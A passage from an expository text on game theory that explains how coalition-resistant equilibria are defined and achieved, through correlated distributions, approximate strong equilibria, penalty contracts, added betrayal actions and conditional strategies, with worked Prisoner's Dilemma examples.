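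Such a distribution always exists. For each coalition and joint action, the average gain is a linear function of the probabilities in $\pi$. The largest of finitely many linear functions is continuous, so it has a minimum on a closed and bounded set. The aims of different coalitions may conflict, but the definition requires only the best compromise between them.

The minimum also limits the loss of welfare. If all $n$ players move together to a welfare maximiser $s^*$, their average gain is the shortfall in welfare divided by $n$. If $v$ is the smallest possible value of $g$, then

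$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[W(s)] \ge W(s^*) - n v.$$

When $v = 0$, the distribution is a correlated version of a sum-strong equilibrium and achieves the maximum welfare.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the answer is a fair coin toss that decides which player cooperates and which defects. Each player expects 2.5. A player who always defects instead would get 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3. If both players always cooperated, each would also get 3. The largest average gain from deviating is therefore 0.5. Under the coin toss $W$ is 5, compared with a maximum of 6 and a value of 2 at the only Nash equilibrium.

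The coin toss is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, because the player told to cooperate gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting. The outcome lasts only if deviating carries a penalty or the players have some other reason to follow the mediator.

The outcome also depends on how one measures a coalition's gain. Liu and colleagues note that their method works with the members' average gain, their total gain, or the largest gain of any member. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of these measures leads to a different outcome.

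| Gain to minimise | Best distribution | Largest gain | Expected $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Each one-sided defection with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Total | Mutual cooperation with probability 0.2, each one-sided defection with probability 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Largest of any member | Mutual cooperation | 2 | 6 |

The last measure counts a joint move to the payoffs 5 and 0 as a gain for the pair, even though one member loses. It favours cooperation because the largest such gain is smallest when both players cooperate.

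In the original pairing game, which has no coalition-proof equilibrium either, the smallest possible value of $g$ is 2.5. Any two players can get 15 between them by naming each other, and the three players' payoffs total 15 in every profile. The pair's total gain therefore equals the third player's current payoff. At least one player averages 5 or more, so some pair can gain at least 2.5 per member. The minimum is reached when player 1 names 2, player 2 names 3 and player 3 names 1.

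#### The correlator and the deviator

Liu and colleagues compute the equilibrium by treating the problem as a zero-sum game between two imaginary players. The correlator chooses a profile, and the deviator chooses a coalition and a joint action for it. The deviator's payoff is the coalition's average gain, which the correlator tries to keep low.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the deviator has the pair switch to cooperation half the time and has each player defect alone a quarter of the time. The expected gain is 1 if the correlator chooses mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and 0.5 if it chooses a one-sided defection. The correlator therefore cannot push the expected gain below 0.5, which confirms that the coin toss is optimal.

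For larger games, the algorithm plays this zero-sum game repeatedly. In each round, each side scores its options against all the other side's past choices, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the option with the best result. The average of the correlator's choices over $T$ rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Each round requires searching a very large set. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ profiles and $(m+1)^n - 1$ combinations of a coalition and a joint action. For 20 players with two actions each, that is about a million profiles and 3.5 billion possible deviations.

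The search is easier if each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Liu and colleagues draw a graph that links two players whenever both affect the same player's payoff. They divide the players into small overlapping groups, arranged as a tree, and solve the problem group by group. The running time grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and $n - 1$ when all players are linked. It is also proportional to the number of permitted coalitions, so that number has to be fairly small.

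Three hardness results show how much room there is for improvement:

- **Single players.** For games with a compact description, even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find when only single players may deviate. Coarse correlated equilibria are much easier to find in many such games, because it is enough to reduce every player's gain to zero or below. Here the algorithm must find the lowest possible value, which may be negative if the coalition of all players is not permitted.
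- **Treewidth.** The exponential dependence on treewidth is unavoidable if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems is true.
- **The smallest gain.** Aumann's definition requires every member to gain, so the natural measure of a coalition's incentive is the smallest gain among its members. Minimising this is NP-hard even approximately, and even for games with a short payoff table.

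With a full payoff table, by contrast, the average version is a linear program, because an average of linear functions is linear. The minimum of linear functions is concave, which makes it much harder to minimise.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with standard learning algorithms, in which players adapt individually. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by cooperating but can also settle on a safer, less rewarding option. The new method reached the cooperative equilibrium, while the standard algorithms reached the safer one. In random games where each player interacts with only some of the others, the standard algorithms' outcomes became more vulnerable to pairs of players changing strategy together as the games grew.

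#### Welfare and individual stability

Liu and colleagues also ask how much welfare players can achieve if they tolerate small incentives to deviate. For each tolerance $\varepsilon$, their "exploitability welfare frontier" gives the highest expected $W$ among distributions from which no single player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to a fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is

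$$W(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 2 + 6\varepsilon & \text{if } 0 \le \varepsilon \le \tfrac12, \\ 5 + \tfrac23\left(\varepsilon - \tfrac12\right) & \text{if } \tfrac12 \le \varepsilon \le 2. \end{cases}$$

The first half unit of tolerance raises welfare from 2 to 5, because it allows one-sided defection to replace mutual defection. Another 1.5 units allow mutual cooperation, which raises welfare only to 6.

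The frontier is always concave and made up of straight segments, so equal increases in $\varepsilon$ never add more welfare as $\varepsilon$ grows. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ guarantees at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maximum welfare, because the concave frontier starts at 0 or above and reaches the maximum by $\varepsilon = 1$, when every distribution is allowed.

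Liu and colleagues use the same method to find points on the frontier, but permit only single players and the coalition of all players to deviate. The full coalition's gain measures the welfare shortfall, so changing the weight on this gain relative to single players' gains traces out the frontier. The frontier ignores coalitions of intermediate size. Even its starting point, the highest welfare with no tolerance, is NP-hard to compute in several common classes of games, including congestion and scheduling games.

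### Ignoring small gains

A profile is an $\alpha$-approximate strong equilibrium if no coalition can multiply every member's payoff by more than $\alpha$. As shown earlier, welfare-maximising profiles are 2-approximate strong equilibria when private values and ties are non-negative and each tie benefits both players equally.

Anshelevich and Sekar (2018), in *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination*, let the two players in a pair benefit unequally from choosing the same option, and every player can choose any option. The welfare-maximising outcome may then not be a strong equilibrium. Suppose matching is worth an extra 1 to player 1 and 10 to player 2. Apart from this benefit, player 1 values option $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 3, while player 2 values $a$ at 5 and $b$ at 0. Welfare is highest when both choose $a$, with payoffs of 1 and 15, but player 1 can triple their payoff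 by moving to $b$.

Some other profile always passes with $\alpha = 2$, and a simple procedure finds one:

1. Put all players at the same starting option.
2. If a player there can gain by leaving, let them move to whichever option is best for them at that moment. Nobody moves more than once.
3. Stop when nobody still at the starting option wants to leave.

Suppose a coalition deviates from the final profile, and consider the first of its members to have left the starting option. All the other members were still there when this player left, so the player's payoff before leaving included the player's ties to all of them. The player's payoff has not fallen below that level since, because nobody leaves an option they have moved to.

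After the joint deviation, the player's new payoff has at most two parts. One is what the player would have got from the new option when they first moved, which was no more than they got from the option they chose. The other comes from ties to people who were then at the starting option, and these were worth no more than the payoff the player gave up. Neither part exceeds the player's payoff in the final profile, so the deviation at most doubles it. A similar argument applies if no member of the coalition ever left the starting option.

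Anshelevich and Sekar show that this outcome has at least half the welfare they guarantee for approximate equilibria against deviations by single players. With equal benefits and many options, the bound is about a quarter of the maximum welfare. Their intermediate results imply a slightly better bound. Let $A$ be the sum of all players' highest private values, and let $B$ be the total value of all ties to both players.

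- Every player ends with at least their highest private value, so $W \ge A$.
- The first player in a pair to leave the starting option gives up their half of the tie only for something at least as good, and a pair that never leaves keeps the whole tie. So $W \ge B/2$.

The maximum welfare is at most $A + B \le 3W$, so the procedure achieves at least a third of it. If one player's benefit from a tie can be up to $\gamma$ times the other's, the guaranteed fraction is $1/(\gamma + 2)$.

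A factor of 2 is demanding, because either players must face a switching cost as large as their current payoff or a designer must pay them a bonus of that size for staying. Smaller payments can be enough to stop single players from deviating from the welfare maximiser. Anshelevich and Sekar prove that a total of at most $A$ is enough. For example, if their algorithm finds only a 1.618-approximate equilibrium with a tenth of the maximum welfare, the payments need not exceed about 16% of the maximum. These payments do not rule out deviations by larger coalitions.

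A designer may also be able to strengthen the ties. Anshelevich and Sekar consider a version without private values in which some pairs benefit fully from being together, some don't benefit at all, and some can never share an option. If the designer gives the pairs that don't benefit a fraction $\omega \ge 1/2$ of the full benefit, a $1/\omega$-approximate strong equilibrium exists. When $\omega = 1$, this is an exact strong equilibrium.

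### Contracts signed beforehand

Players can also change their own payoffs before the game. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, studies agreements under which a player who defects gives up some payoff that nobody else receives. If defecting costs 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs become:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

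Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation is the only strong equilibrium. It is also sum-strong. Neither player incurs the penalty in equilibrium, so each gets the full payoff of 3.

Fligler extends this result to $n$ players, provided that any two of them face a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the others do. If two or more players leave full cooperation together, each of them does worse even without a contract, because joint defection hurts every pair. Only a player who defects alone can gain, so each penalty just has to exceed the largest such gain. Full cooperation then becomes the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strong even if coalitions can make transfers.

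Penalties of this size may not be enough in other games. In one of Fligler's examples, three players get 8 each if they all cooperate, which gives the highest total. If two defect, they get 11 each and the third gets 1. A player can gain at most 1 by defecting alone, so Fligler's rule sets the penalty at 2. Full cooperation is then the only Nash equilibrium, but two players can still defect together and get 9 each after the penalty.

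A larger penalty would solve this problem. If the players in a finite game agree that anyone who leaves a chosen profile loses more than the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, then nobody can gain by changing action, whatever the rest of a coalition does. The profile is therefore a strong equilibrium. This works for any profile, so players could protect a very bad outcome as easily as the welfare maximiser.

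The contract requires someone who can observe each player's action and enforce the loss. The players must also be willing to sign it. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a refusal leaves the players with mutual defection.

The lost payoff must not go to another player, who could return part of it. In another of Fligler's examples, full cooperation gives three players 7, 7 and 11. If player 1 defects alone, they get 16, 5 and 3. Suppose a contract makes player 1 pay player 2 10 for defecting, which changes these payoffs to 6, 15 and 3. If player 2 then gives 2 back, players 1 and 2 end up with 8 and 13, more than the 7 each gets from full cooperation.

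### Added actions

A designer can sometimes stop a group from deviating by giving its members a reason to betray one another. *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) illustrates this with three pirates who share 300 coins. Each gets 100 unless exactly two defect, in which case those two get 150 each. Full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but any two pirates can gain by defecting together.

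Now suppose each pirate can also choose to betray. If one pirate defects and another betrays while the third cooperates, the betrayer gets all 300 coins. If two betray, the third pirate gets all the coins. Two pirates can still plan to defect for 150 each, but either could get 300 by betraying the other instead. No coalition has a profitable deviation that all its members would want to carry out, so full cooperation is semi-strong.

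Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium of a finite game semi-strong by adding actions. For a pure equilibrium, each player needs only one new action, to report anyone who has left the equilibrium. A player who makes the only report, and makes it correctly, gets more than any payoff in the original game, while those they report get less than any original payoff. A false report also leads to a very low payoff.

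In the pairing game, this can protect the profile in which players 1 and 2 name each other and player 3 names player 1. Players 2 and 3 could still plan to name each other for payoffs of 9 and 6, but each would do better by reporting the other.

When players randomise, a single action does not reveal whether someone has deviated. Geffner and Tennenholtz therefore let players bet on one another's actions. If player $j$ takes an action with probability $p$ in equilibrium, a bet on it wins $1 - p$ if correct and loses $p$ otherwise. The bet is worth nothing on average as long as $j$ follows the equilibrium. If $j$ takes the action more often, with probability $q$, it is worth

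$$q(1 - p) - (1 - q)p = q - p > 0.$$

A correct bet also heavily penalises $j$. In any coalition that deviates profitably, some member has changed behaviour, so other members have an incentive to bet on that player, who then wants to change back.

The extended game can have other Nash equilibria, in which players place bets that hurt someone else but don't benefit the bettor. No player gets more in any of these than in the original equilibrium.

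The designer must be able to observe actions and set the payoffs for all the new outcomes, including rewards larger than any in the original game. In *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) suggest that the designer could even bluff about the new actions, since nobody uses them in the intended equilibrium. The method can protect only an outcome that is already a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could protect mutual defection but not the welfare-maximising outcome.

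### Conditional strategies

Cooperation is also easier to support if players' actions can depend on what others do, instead of staying fixed when someone deviates. Geffner and Tennenholtz report work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on mediators who can act for players with their permission. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both hand over their choice, and defect for a player who hands it over alone. It is then a strong equilibrium for both to hand over their choice, because a player who refuses alone gets at most 1 instead of 3, and the two cannot both get more than 3 by deviating together.

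In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) let players write such conditions themselves. Each player submits a rule that gives an action for every combination of the others' actions. A profile is consistent if every player's action follows their own rule. If exactly one consistent profile is at least as good for everyone as every other consistent profile, it is the outcome. Otherwise, the players disagree and all get the worst payoff in the game.

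Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit the rule "cooperate if the other cooperates, and defect if the other defects". Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these rules, but both players prefer mutual cooperation, so they get 3 each. If one player switches to always defecting, only mutual defection is consistent, and that player gets 1.

Bastianello and Ismail prove that conditional strategies can support a two-player outcome exactly when each player gets at least the amount they could guarantee themselves alone. If the outcome is also weakly Pareto efficient, the players cannot both gain by deviating together, so the result is a strong equilibrium in conditional strategies. A welfare-maximising outcome of a two-player game therefore qualifies unless one of the players could guarantee themselves more. For example, if the temptation payoff in the Prisoner's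 Dilemma is 7, welfare is highest when only one player defects, but the cooperator gets 0 and could guarantee 1 by defecting.

Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, suitable rules can support every profile, because any player who deviates alone causes a disagreement. Resistance to deviations by single players therefore no longer distinguishes one profile from another, so the paper also defines a version that coalitions cannot profitably leave and gives a sufficient condition for it to exist.

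Conditional strategies require a computer or trusted third party that can apply everyone's rules and impose the disagreement payoff. The rules can also become very long. With ten players and two actions each, a rule must specify a response to each of the 512 combinations of the others' actions, so each player has $2^{512}$ possible rules.

Even with such rules, a coalition can gain by deviating if outsiders cannot affect the payoffs its members get from the deviation. In the original pairing game, two players can submit rules that always name each other and get 9 and 6 whatever rule the third player has chosen. At every pure outcome, some pair gains by doing this, so the game has no strong equilibrium in pure conditional strategies either.
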